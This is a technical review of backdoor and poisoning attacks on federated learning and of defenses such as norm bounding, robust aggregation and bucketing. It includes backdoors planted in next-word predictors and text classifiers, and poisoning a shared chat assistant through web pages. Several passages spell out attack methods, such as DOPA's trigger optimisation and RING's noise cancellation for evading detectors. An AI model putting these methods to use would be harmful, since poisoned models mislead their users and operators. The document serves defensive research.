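Lycklama and colleagues attribute the problem to models' need to memorize rare examples. Real datasets contain many kinds of input that each appear only a few times, such as cars photographed from odd angles. No single kind matters much, but together they make up a significant part of the data. According to a theory they cite, a model can do well on such inputs only by memorizing individual examples, and a model that can memorize a rare, correctly labeled example can also memorize a mislabeled one. The server cannot tell them apart because no other client has data on Southwest planes.

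Other experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found it easier to plant backdoors in a wider version of their image network, which can memorize more, and harder to plant them in smaller text models, which were also less accurate at their main task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a small next-word predictor with GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, the backdoors faded much more slowly. The noise in *Attack of the Tails* stopped the model from giving Southwest planes the false label, but also made it worse at giving them the true one.

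Still, a norm bound makes rare backdoors harder to plant. A phone that takes part once can add at most B/n to the average, whether its data is true or false, so one person's unusual habit barely changes the model. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones has about as much influence as an honest 0.01% of users who share a habit. If the operator wants a keyboard to learn the slang of such a small group, it will be hard to stop it from learning a backdoor from an attacker with the same number of phones.

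### Does the attacker have to be there every round?

Lycklama and colleagues do not think that their own successful attack is a serious threat to large systems. They argue that an attacker would need more than 1% of all clients to be present round after round, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, agree that a server that selects clients at random is unlikely to keep picking the same few attackers. Each of the 14 malicious clients in their attack therefore sends a single scaled-up update, which a norm bound would shrink.

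The 1% figure does not come from an experiment. *RoFL* reports tests with one attacker per round (2.5% to 3.3% of the round's participants) and with more, but none with fewer. The right measure is also the attackers' share of all updates over the whole run, rather than how often they are present, because larger rounds include attackers more often but dilute their updates more.

If honest clients never undid any of the attack, an attacker with a smaller share would need proportionally more rounds. On the digits, 75 rounds at 3.3% give the same total push as 2,500 rounds at 0.1% or 25,000 at 0.01%. On the photos, 500 rounds at 2.5% correspond to 12,500 at 0.1% or 125,000 at 0.01%. Even on this assumption, which favors the attacker, only the digit backdoor at 0.1% would fit within the 10,000 rounds of a long production run, so the reply in *RoFL* holds up fairly well for these two targets.

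Honest clients undo part of the attack between the rounds the attacker joins. Zhang and colleagues tested a next-word predictor with 10 clients per round and one attacker in 40 consecutive rounds. The backdoor completed common phrases about people's skin color with insults. It lasted 17 rounds after an ordinary attack and 70 after Neurotoxin. When the attacker joined only every second round, it lasted 11 and 51 rounds. Weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, reduced the original 17 and 70 rounds to 13 and 41.

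A larger test in the same paper used 100 clients per round, and only 150 of its 300,000 updates, or 0.05%, were malicious. The ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 154. This is weak evidence that so small an attacker can succeed, because the attacker made up 1% of each round it joined and those rounds came close together. Random selection would have spread the same 150 updates over the whole run, about one every 20 rounds. In the toy model, if honest clients undo 1% of the shift each round, 150 attacks in a row build up about 14 times as much shift as the same number spread out this way.

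Neurotoxin is also hard to use when attackers appear at random, because it uses the model's change from the previous round, and a phone that the server rarely selects won't have received the previous model. Wen and colleagues had the attacker estimate the change from its own data instead. The backdoor lasted longer than an ordinary one but took a long time to plant, and Anticipate did better overall.

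Neurotoxin's backdoor on the Swedish 7s, a truly rare target, stayed above 50% accuracy for thousands of rounds, too long for Zhang and colleagues to measure its lifespan. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients compromised, the attacker has a client in about one round in 200, and a backdoor that durable would hardly fade in between. But the attacker planted this one by controlling a tenth of the clients in each round for 200 rounds. The test shows that such a backdoor can last, but not whether occasional clipped updates could plant one.

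### A word that nobody uses

The most worrying results at low attacker shares involve rare words. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) used meaningless triggers such as "cf" and "mn" to make the model assign the attacker's chosen label to any text containing them. After training normally, the attacker changed only the trigger's embedding, which honest clients hardly ever update because the trigger rarely appears in their data.

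But the rest of the model keeps changing, and the poisoned embedding has to keep working with it. Yoo and Kwak therefore trained the embedding against several versions of the model at once, all of which the attacker had received in earlier rounds. This method, which they call gradient ensembling, raised the final success rate in every setting, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

Without clipping, the backdoor on short movie reviews worked over 90% of the time with 0.1% of clients compromised. With 10 clients per round, that meant an attacker took part about twice in the 200-round run. In a separate test on news articles with 1% of clients compromised, the server clipped updates to a length of 0.5, which did not reduce accuracy. Clipping disturbed the backdoor during training, but the final success rate was nearly the same as without it. Adding weak noise also did little, and the backdoor still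 worked about 75% of the time at a noise level that noticeably harmed the main task.

The table compares the tests with the lowest attacker shares. The first column of figures gives the attacker's share of updates during the attack, and the second gives its share over the whole run.

| Test | During the attack | Whole run | Clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, planes as trucks | 0.1% | 0.1% | None mentioned | Backdoor grows slowly |
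| Wen and colleagues, pixel pattern on photos | 2% | 0.5% | Yes | 60% success at the end |
| Zhang and colleagues, next word | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | Above 50% for 154 rounds after the attack |
| Yoo and Kwak, movie reviews | 0.1% | 0.1% | No | Over 90% success |
| Yoo and Kwak, news articles | 1% | 1% | Yes | Nearly as successful as without clipping |

None of these tests combines clipping with an attacker who has a steady share of 0.1% or less. For rare words, the total push gives a rough estimate of how long such an attacker might need. The news test lasted 50 rounds, so at the same bound attackers would need 500 rounds at 0.1% or 5,000 at 0.01% to push as far. Both are within the range of production runs, unlike most of the figures for *RoFL*.

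This estimate is too pessimistic because the server in the experiment used momentum, which repeats 90% of each step in the next round, 81% in the round after that, and so on. One malicious update could therefore move the embedding up to ten times as far as it would under plain averaging. Without momentum, the attackers might need up to 5,000 rounds at an attacker share of 0.1% and 50,000 at 0.01%. Yoo and Kwak note that the share may be far smaller in systems with more than 10,000 clients.

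Clipping fails to stop this attack because nearly all clients propose no change to the trigger's embedding. The coordinate-wise median stops it for the same reason, since the median change is close to zero. With the median, the backdoor's success did not rise noticeably until about 20% of clients were malicious, but combining the updates took four to five times as long. Multi-Krum also worked when fewer than 10% were malicious, but it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the median, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped their Anticipate attack, which they had designed to beat clipping, but noticeably reduced accuracy.

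How much harm a rare backdoor can do depends on who supplies the inputs. Wang and colleagues expect backdoors on naturally occurring rare inputs to affect few people, who may all belong to the same small group, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting. A keyboard backdoor that responds to "cf" is nearly harmless because people seldom type it. But a system that recommends articles or drafts replies to emails processes text sent by strangers, so an attacker can put "cf" in every message.

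## What can attackers who design for the defense achieve?

An attacker who designs for norm bounding has only one setting to find out, the bound B, and some servers send it to every client. A rough formula shows how the attacker can use this. Suppose a model with a working backdoor lies at a distance D from the current one, a fraction f of the clients are malicious, and each sends an update of length L at an angle θ to the direction of the backdoored model. If honest clients undo nothing, the number of rounds the attackers need is about

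D / (f · L · cos θ)

With D = 0.5, f = 0.1%, L = 2 and perfectly aimed updates (cos θ = 1), that is 250 rounds.

Norm bounding limits only L. The attacker can still raise L to exactly B, aim its updates more accurately, and keep them pointed in the same direction from round to round. It can also reduce D by choosing a backdoor that is easier to plant, as the attackers who used rare inputs did. Raising f takes more devices. Recent attacks have used all of these methods, usually with a much larger f than a phone network is likely to face.

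### One client in 20

The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* knows the server's rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update in a round before sending its own. The main tests trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives the smallest number of attackers that defeated each defense. A defense seems to count as defeated if the backdoor worked more than half the time.

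| Defense | Attackers needed, out of 20 | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |

Median-of-means puts clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest to the median length, and adds a little noise. Multi-Metrics scores each update by its distance from the others on three measures and keeps the best-scoring 30%.

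The attack on norm bounding only rescales a backdoored update to length B, so the attacker needs to know B but not the honest updates. The attack on Krum does require the honest updates, because it searches along the line between the malicious update and the honest average for the most harmful point that Krum would still select. Since Krum keeps a single update, the attacker then determines the whole step.

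Median-of-means withstood one attacker but failed against two. The attackers send enormous updates, which ruin the averages of the groups they fall into and shift the median for each parameter slightly toward the attackers' side. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so together these shifts move the model a long way.

Clipping weakened the backdoor a little, from 99.6% to 90.5%, and the clipped model was the most accurate in the table. An operator who watched only accuracy would therefore have seen no sign of a problem. The paper does not state the value of B, so this result can't be converted into a distance the way the digit test results can.

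*Hammer and Anvil* also proposes combining norm bounding with a little extra training on clean data once the model is finished. Norm bounding prevents large changes to the model, and the extra training easily removes small ones, so fewer attacks should survive both. With 2,000 clean images for the extra training, the attacker needed four of the 20 clients, instead of one, to defeat norm bounding, and the backdoor then worked 68% of the time.

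The same extra training worked better with FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics. Even with eight attackers among 20 clients, attack success rates were only 14%, 27% and 36% respectively, though the models' accuracy was 75% to 80%. But these three rules have to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Combining the extra training with norm bounding could work using only the sum of the updates. It would still need clean data that resembles the clients' data, and operators often choose federated learning because they don't have such data.

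### Fitting the trigger to the model

Most backdoor attacks fix the trigger in advance and change the model until it responds. An attacker who can choose the trigger can also look for a pattern that the model already almost responds to. This reduces D, and norm bounding does nothing to prevent it.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, built an attack of this kind for a single malicious client. The trigger is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of a photo. Whenever the server selects the attacker's client, the attacker does the following:

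1. It makes three copies of the current model and trains each on a different part of its own data at a different learning rate. The copies stand in for the different directions in which honest clients will pull the model.
2. It adjusts the colors of the patch so that all three copies give the attacker's answer. When the copies agree on how the patch should change, it takes a larger step.
3. It puts the patch on some of its photos, labels them with the attacker's answer, trains on them and sends the resulting update.

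The attacker doesn't know which defense the server uses, so this isn't strictly an adaptive attack. The server picked 10 of the 100 clients at random each round, so it would select the attacker about five times over the attack's 50 rounds. The table compares DOPA with two earlier attacks that also use one client each. Neurotoxin keeps its trigger fixed, while A3FL, from 2023, optimizes the trigger as DOPA does, but only against the global model.

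| Attack | No defense | B = 1.0 | B = 0.1 | Weak DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% | 97.5% |
| DOPA | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

Clipping updates to a length of 0.1 is very strict. If clients are weighted equally, five such updates, each averaged with nine others, can move the model by at most about 0.05 in total. The backdoor still worked nine times out of ten. Weak DP, which clipped at 1.0 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 per parameter, had no effect on DOPA.

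Qin and colleagues also put a DOPA patch on photos and showed them to a clean model that no attacker had touched. The model gave the attacker's answer 50% of the time, so at least half of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 may have nothing to do with poisoning. The patch works partly as an adversarial example, an input designed to fool an ordinary model, and no rule for combining updates can prevent that.

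Poisoning did matter on a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet. The patch had little effect by itself, since it worked less than 1% of the time when the server used Krum. It worked 90% of the time with norm clipping and 20% of the time with the coordinate-wise median.

These results need to be replicated because every attack experiment used the same random seed. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack did better with clipping (90%) than with no defense (78%), which suggests that chance had a large effect. The attack also began from a model that was already trained. Honest clients had little left to learn, so a bound of 0.1 could look harmless, but it would limit a model trained from scratch to moving at most 0.1 per round. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, a patch like this seldom appears by accident, so the attacker must also be able to alter the photos that the finished model receives.

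Still, the comparison shows how fast attacks have improved. With the same share of clients and a bound of 1.0, Neurotoxin (2022) achieved nothing and A3FL (2023) succeeded almost every time. A tighter bound of 0.1 prevented most of A3FL's success but did little to stop DOPA (2025). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neurotoxin, which needs more than 50 rounds and more clients, but it is a reason not to rely on a bound just because it stopped attacks from a few years ago.

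### Noise that cancels out

Attackers who also face a detector have a second problem, because an update that is effective at planting a backdoor may look different from honest updates. RING, an attack by Li and colleagues, solves this problem in systems where each client adds privacy noise to its own update.

Each attacker in a round draws random noise of the usual size, and then subtracts the average of all the attackers' draws. For m attackers, the noise that attacker j adds is

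ζⱼ = zⱼ − (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) / m

These terms always add up to zero. Suppose three attackers each want to raise a parameter by 1, and their random draws are 5, −2 and 3. Each subtracts the average draw, 2, from its own draw and adds the result to its update. The added terms are 3, −4 and 1, so the attackers send 4, −3 and 2. These values look random, but they sum to 3, the same total the attackers would have contributed without noise. The noise in honest updates doesn't cancel this way.

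The disguise improves with the number of attackers. With m attackers, each one's noise has (m − 1)/m of the normal variance, which is half for two attackers and 83% for six. Two attackers also stand out because their noise vectors are exact opposites. On handwritten digits, two attackers had a success rate of 4% against a detector called MESAS, while four reached 93%.

Li and colleagues tested RING against six detection defenses, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, on three image datasets and one dataset of tweets. They used 120 clients, with 30 in each round. Attackers made up 20% of the clients in every round, as in the preliminary study that showed how noise hides malicious updates. RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attacks that added ordinary noise and 51.9% for attacks that added none.

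However, many of the attacked models were so inaccurate that they were hardly worth attacking. The privacy noise left the digit classifier about 90% accurate, but the CIFAR-10 model typically classified only about a quarter to a third of photos correctly. The tweet classifier was right about 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. A backdoor in a model that nobody would deploy poses little threat, so the digit results deserve the most weight.

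RING also depends on the server picking several attackers in the same round. In the main tests, the server picked clients in a fixed order that put six attackers in each round. When it picked clients at random and 5% of all clients were malicious, only half of the rounds included two or more attackers. The success rate then ranged from 21% to 72% on digits, depending on the defense, and from 54% to 85% on CIFAR-10.

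If each round samples 1,000 phones from a population of ten million, the same calculation gives two or more attackers in 26% of rounds when 0.1% of phones are malicious, and in 0.5% of rounds when 0.01% are. Attackers would still sometimes be sampled together, but they would make up only a fraction of a percent of the phones in the round.

We can learn little from the RING tests about weak DP as Sun and colleagues defined it. The tests use sample-level noise, which each client adds during its own training to hide single examples in its data. In weak DP, only the server adds noise, and Li and colleagues note that this would leave RING with nothing to imitate. They also tried strong server noise as a countermeasure. It cut the attack's success on digits from 99.9% to 42%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing.

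They also did not test norm bounding alone. RING's noise would not help against it, because noise makes an update longer and leaves less of the permitted norm for the backdoor. The noise would also be useless under secure aggregation, where the server can't run a detector. RING is mainly a warning to operators who plan to add a detector on top of privacy noise.

### Wrecking the model in one direction

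PoisonedFL, an untargeted attack by Xie, Fang and Gong, pushes the model in one direction throughout training. Its fake clients need only the models the server sends out.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, set out to design an attack in which the malicious devices never communicate. They wanted to avoid coordination because an attacker who coordinates 200,000 phones needs a command server, which firewalls can detect and investigators can shut down. Malware that computes everything on the phone doesn't need that server.

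Each infected device first trains honestly, which gives it a local model φ. It then sends

φ − μ · φ / ‖φ‖

where μ sets how far the malicious model is from the honest one. By the paper's definitions, φ is the whole local model, so subtracting a multiple of it shrinks every parameter toward zero by the same percentage. That would explain how the attack does without communication. All the devices start from the same model and therefore push in nearly the same direction, and since the model changes slowly, they also do so from one round to the next.

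The device calculates μ from how much the global model changed in each past round. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and μ is the length of the resulting vector. The rationale is that steps of about this size have passed the server's defense before. But the calculation requires past global models, and a phone that takes part only once or twice in a training run will have few of them.

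One test simulated 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, over 500 rounds of training on the Purchase shopping records. The main text instead describes a population of 50,000, of which the server samples 1% per round. Without an attack, the models were 72% to 75% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost under attack, measured over the last tenth of the rounds.

| Server's rule | Loss from XFED | Loss from PoisonedFL |
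|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| Clipping, then clustering | 70.8 | 4.4 |
| FLAME | 71.0 | 4.4 |
| FLTrust | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The test did not include plain norm bounding. The closest defense tested clips every update, sorts the updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. Against XFED, it did no better than plain averaging. The clustering may be the reason, since it can exclude honest clients and so increase the attackers' share. Clipping alone keeps all the honest updates, but with a clipping bound of B and 20% malicious clients, attackers could still push the model by up to 0.2B per round, or 100B over 500 rounds.

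FLTrust was the only defense that stopped both attacks. The server keeps a small clean dataset (100 examples here), computes its own update from it, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. When the clean data was unbalanced, accuracy on the shopping records fell from 74% to 62%. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust to operators who can collect clean data, but say that storing client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. They recommend Multi-Krum to operators who have no clean data and expect fewer than 20% of clients to be malicious.

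In a separate test on digits with 100 clients, Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%. XFED defeated five of the defenses at 5%, while earlier attacks needed 20% to do as much damage. They present this as evidence that federated learning is much less secure than people believed. Malware that works alone makes a large attack easier to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of phones the attacker must infect.

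### Out of ten million phones

The table shows how many phones each of these shares represents in a system of ten million. The first two rows show the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

| Test | Attackers' share of all clients | Phones out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic limit for model poisoning | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Realistic limit for data poisoning | 0.1% | 10,000 |
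| DOPA | 1% | 100,000 |
| XFED, lowest share on digits | 1% | 100,000 |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, norm bounding | 5% | 500,000 |
| RING, lowest share | 5% | 500,000 |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, median-of-means | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| RING, main tests | 20% | 2,000,000 |
| XFED, shopping records | 20% | 2,000,000 |

PoisonedFL adds fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Xie, Fang and Gong tested it with one fake client for every five genuine ones. At that ratio, an attacker would need two million fake phones here.

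None of these tests uses a share of attackers between 0.01% and 0.1%. DOPA comes closest at 1%, ten times the upper limit. These attacks therefore haven't refuted the claim that norm bounding protects large systems from rare attackers, but they haven't tested it either.

The limits are less firm than the table suggests, because an attacker can afford a certain number of phones, and the percentage they make up depends on the size of the system. The 100,000 phones that make up 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 1% of a ten-million-phone system, the share in the DOPA test. An operator should therefore estimate how many devices an attacker could afford and divide by its own number of clients, instead of adopting 0.01% as a standard.

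DOPA might also work with fewer attackers, given enough rounds. At a bound of 0.1, it succeeded with a total push of about 0.05. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, they could push the model that far in 500 rounds at the same bound, or in 50 rounds at a bound of 1.0. If 0.01% were malicious, they would need 5,000 rounds at a bound of 0.1, or 500 at a bound of 1.0. These estimates all fit within a long production run of 10,000 rounds.

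This estimate assumes that honest clients undo none of the attacker's progress, which favors the attacker, especially when hundreds of rounds pass between malicious updates. But DOPA's backdoors lasted well when Qin and colleagues stopped the attack after 50 rounds and kept training. With the trimmed mean, the backdoor still worked up to round 1,200, and with some other defenses it worked close to 100% of the time until the test ended at round 2,000. Testing DOPA with 0.1% malicious clients against a sensible norm bound would be more informative than testing another attack with 20%.

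How much the existing tests count against norm bounding depends on what people want from a defense. Security researchers normally test against the worst case. *Hammer and Anvil* takes this approach from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, because a system that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. Norm bounding and most competing defenses fail by this standard.

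But a defense that fails a worst-case test may still be good enough in practice, even though one that passes is also safe in easier cases. Defenders of simple methods claimed that attackers with 5% of the clients don't occur in large systems. A simulation with 20 clients can't refute that, and the defenders never claimed that clipping would stop such an attacker.

Some of the worst-case assumptions are more realistic than others. An attacker can realistically know the bound B and use all of it, and defeating norm bounding required nothing more. The attacker's share of each round is unrealistic for phones, but in a consortium of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member is exactly 5% of every round. For such a group, the test in *Hammer and Anvil* describes an ordinary insider, except that it assumes the attacker knows other members' updates, which the attack on norm bounding doesn't use.

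### A little poison in many clients

All these shares count the clients an attacker controls, but an attacker may not need to control any if clients train on outside material. Suppose several companies jointly train a chat assistant, and each collects part of its training text from the web. Someone who publishes enough poisoned pages could get a few into every company's data, so that each company would be an honest client with slightly poisoned data.

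Norm bounding is of little use when the poison is spread across many clients, because no single update has to be unusual. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and send updates of length 2 straight toward a backdoor, they move the average update 0.002 in that direction. If half of all clients hold a little poisoned data, they move the average just as far when each of their updates has a component of only 0.004 toward the backdoor, which is 1/500 of a bound of 2. A bound tight enough to remove that component would also remove nearly everything the clients had learned.

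Robust averages have the same difficulty. Multi-Krum is designed to exclude updates that are far from the others, but here there may be none. The coordinate-wise median limits the influence of a minority, but it shifts if most clients' updates shift slightly in the same direction. Capping the number of examples per client doesn't help when every client stays within the cap.

Shejwalkar and colleagues spread false data evenly over 50 simulated organizations, and the models stayed accurate. But they tested untargeted attacks, in which many correct labels for the same kinds of input can counteract the false ones. Correct data would do little to counteract a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. To stop such a backdoor, the companies would have to find the poisoned pages before training or test the finished model for backdoors.

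Phone keyboards are less exposed to this problem because they learn from what their users type. An attacker would have to get a large number of users to type the phrase themselves, not just send them a poisoned message.

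## What does strong client heterogeneity change?

Clients' data can differ widely. Phone users write in different languages about different things, and one hospital may treat mostly children while another treats mostly the elderly. Updates from honest clients then differ too. This gives an attacker whose updates are clipped more influence, makes a norm bound distort honest training, and can cause a robust average to discard honest clients' updates.

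### Honest updates that cancel

Suppose a round has 49 honest clients and one attacker, and every update has length B. If the honest updates all point the same way, they add up to 49B, and the attacker's update is about 2% of that. If the honest updates are all at right angles to each other, they add up to only √49 · B = 7B, and the attacker's update is about 14% of that. Norm bounding limits the attacker to moving the model by B/50 in both cases, so the attacker's relative influence grows only because the honest updates move the model less.

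For the cases in between, let c be the average cosine between two honest updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum of m honest updates of length B then has length

B · √(m + m(m − 1)c)

The table gives the attackers' push as a share of the honest movement, assuming that all attackers push the same way.

| Average cosine (c) | 1 attacker among 50 clients | 5 attackers among 5,000 clients |
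|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 0.32% |
| 0.01 | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 14.3% | 7.1% |

In large rounds, the share settles near f/√c, where f is the fraction of clients that are compromised, unless c is extremely small. Attackers therefore become ten times as strong relative to honest clients when c falls to a hundredth of its former value. At c = 0, honest clients have no common direction, and the model would learn very little even without an attack.

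The ratio matters because training takes longer when honest updates cancel. If it takes twice as many rounds, attackers get twice as many chances to submit malicious updates. An operator could raise the server learning rate instead, but that scales up the attackers' updates by the same factor.

### Unusual clients under a single bound

A norm bound can also change what the model learns when nobody attacks. Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, x. The best value of x is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth, and each client's update is its best value minus x. Plain averaging settles at x = 1, where nine updates of −1 balance one of +9. If the server clips updates at B = 1, the tenth client's update can be at most 1, and the model settles at about x = 0.11.

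A bound of 9 would let the model settle at 1 again, but it would also give an attacker more influence. If an eleventh client always pushes upward as hard as the bound allows, it raises the point where the model settles by 0.9 when B = 9 and by 0.11 when B = 1. The tight bound limits both the attacker and the unusual honest client because the server cannot tell them apart.

*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that clipping updates to a fixed length before applying a robust rule breaks the rule's formal guarantee, which limits the squared error to a multiple of the variance among honest updates. For example, if every honest client sends (10, 0), the variance is zero, so the output must be exactly (10, 0), but clipping at 2 gives (2, 0). This failure is mild because the model still moves in the right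 direction.

In one experiment, ten honest clients had extremely different shares of a digit dataset, and three attackers took part in every round. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 2 before taking a robust average worked well against attackers who reversed their updates, but failed completely against attackers who trained on wrong labels.

One proposed bound adapts to each round. The server clips only the longest updates, reducing them to the length of the longest unclipped one. For n clients, of whom a may be attackers, it clips 2(a/n)(n − a) updates, rounded down. With 13 clients and three attackers, that is four updates. With 1,000 clients and one attacker, it is one, so honest clients with unusual data would rarely have their updates clipped. This version keeps the robust rule's guarantee, with a multiple at most three times as large. The proof doesn't cover clipping followed by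 plain averaging, because plain averaging has no such guarantee.

### Robust rules that drop honest clients

The median and Krum are meant to return an update typical of the majority, but when clients are very different, there may be no typical update. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. If 26 honest clients send −1 and 25 honest clients send +1, the average is almost zero, but the median and Krum both return −1, which leaves out nearly half of the clients.

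The same paper tested this on handwritten digits. One test had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the other, five of the 25 clients were attackers who all copied the updates of one honest client. A server can't filter out these copies without also rejecting the client they imitate. In the table, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centered clipping limits each update's distance from a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result, and is the same as norm bounding if the guess is zero.

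| Rule | No attack, similar clients | No attack, different clients | Copying attack, different clients | Copying attack, different clients, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

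When clients held different data, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits, even without an attack. The copying attack hurt them far more than it hurt plain averaging, which only gave the copied client too much weight.

Centered clipping did almost as well as the plain average, which is encouraging for norm bounding. But the test is weak evidence of how well clipping stops attackers, because the copied updates had norms no larger than those of honest updates. The bound may also have been loose enough to leave most updates unchanged.

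The last column shows bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose. The server puts clients into random groups, averages each group's updates, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance but can double the share of inputs that contain an attacker. When there are few attackers, the groups can be much larger. If one of 1,000 clients is malicious, groups of 50 give 20 averages, and the attacker can affect only one of them. A good robust rule can come closer to plain averaging as attackers become rarer.

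The pattern seen with digits also appears with photos. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with very different clients, sampling 10 of 100 in each round. Without attackers, accuracy averaged over all rounds was 27% with Krum, 48% with the median, 52% with Multi-Krum and 55% with the trimmed mean. Using Krum instead of the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, while none of the six attacks, with two attackers present, lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by more than 10. The comparison leaves out plain averaging and norm bounding, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been.

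### An error that no rule can avoid

The usual measure of heterogeneity is the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the honest average:

ζ² = average over honest clients of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training method, there is a problem on which attackers can keep the squared gradient norm of the honest clients' loss above a constant times fζ², where f is the fraction of clients that are malicious and ζ² bounds the variance between honest clients' gradients. More rounds of training don't help, because the server can't tell attackers from honest clients with unusual data.

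For example, suppose the model has a single parameter x, whose best value is 0 for 999 clients and 100 for one. The right answer is the average, 0.1, if the odd client is honest, and 0 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. The smallest possible worst-case squared error is therefore 0.05² = 0.0025. This is about fζ²/4, where f = 1/1000 and ζ² is about 10 when the odd client is honest.

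Norm bounding treats the odd client as malicious. With B = 2, the model settles at 0.002, which is nearly right if that client is an attacker but far too low if it is honest, since the correct value is then 0.1. A small limit on the attackers' influence therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is accurate, because the bound may have caused a larger error by clipping honest clients.

A fixed ζ² is also a poor description of some ordinary problems, because disagreement between clients can grow without limit as the model gets worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore used a measure with two constants, here called G and b:

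average over honest clients of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + b² · ‖ḡ‖²

G describes the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and b describes how fast disagreement grows with the average gradient. They proved that no method can guarantee a useful result once attackers reach a share of

1 / (2 + b²)

This is called the breakdown point. It is one half if b = 0, a quarter if b² = 2, and 1% if b² = 98. Below it, the worst-case squared gradient is at least

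(1/4) · f · G² / (1 − (2 + b²) · f)

An experiment tested the prediction with ten honest clients, each holding digits of only one class, and one to nine attackers. Four robust rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. Earlier theory had not explained these failures because it put the breakdown point at one half.

The breakdown point is closely related to how much honest updates cancel out. Suppose G = 0, there are many honest clients, and their gradients all have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of c. Then 1 + b² = 1/c, and the breakdown point is c/(1 + c), which is 9% for c = 0.1 and 1% for c = 0.01. An attacker with 0.1% of clients would reach it only if c were about 0.001 or lower.

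A model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once can avoid the otherwise unavoidable error. All honest gradients then shrink to zero together, so G = 0, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach an optimum despite attackers, provided b is not too large. They think models can fit every honest client's data in most realistic settings. This is less plausible for a small keyboard model, since two people may finish the same sentence differently and no model can predict both endings with certainty. A model that can fit every client is also better able to memorize a rare backdoor.

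### What the theory guarantees against rare attackers

At realistic attacker shares, the unavoidable error is small. The lower bound on the worst-case gradient norm is about 1.6% of G with f = 0.1% and a moderate b, and about 0.5% with f = 0.01%. However, an operator needs an upper bound on the damage, which these figures don't provide.

Such a guarantee exists if every client sends an exact gradient in every round. The server must replace each gradient with the average of its nearest neighbors and then apply a robust rule. Putting 0.1% into the formula gives a final gradient of at most about 13% of G, again for moderate b. This bound is informative, but the method compares every pair of clients, so it can't run on a billion phones.

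Sampling makes the guarantee much weaker. In their work on client sampling, Allouah and colleagues first choose a number of attackers, a, that no round is likely to exceed. They then limit the average squared gradient over the run. Once training has gone on long enough, the part of their limit that comes from heterogeneity is

990 · κ · ζ²

where κ is the robust rule's multiple and can't be lower than a/(n − 2a) for n clients per round. The table uses that lowest value, with 500 rounds and a 99% chance that no round has more than a attackers.

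| Clients per round | Compromised fraction | Attackers to allow for (a) | Limit on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 4 | 94ζ² |
| 50 | 0.01% | 3 | 68ζ² |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 19 | 3.8ζ² |
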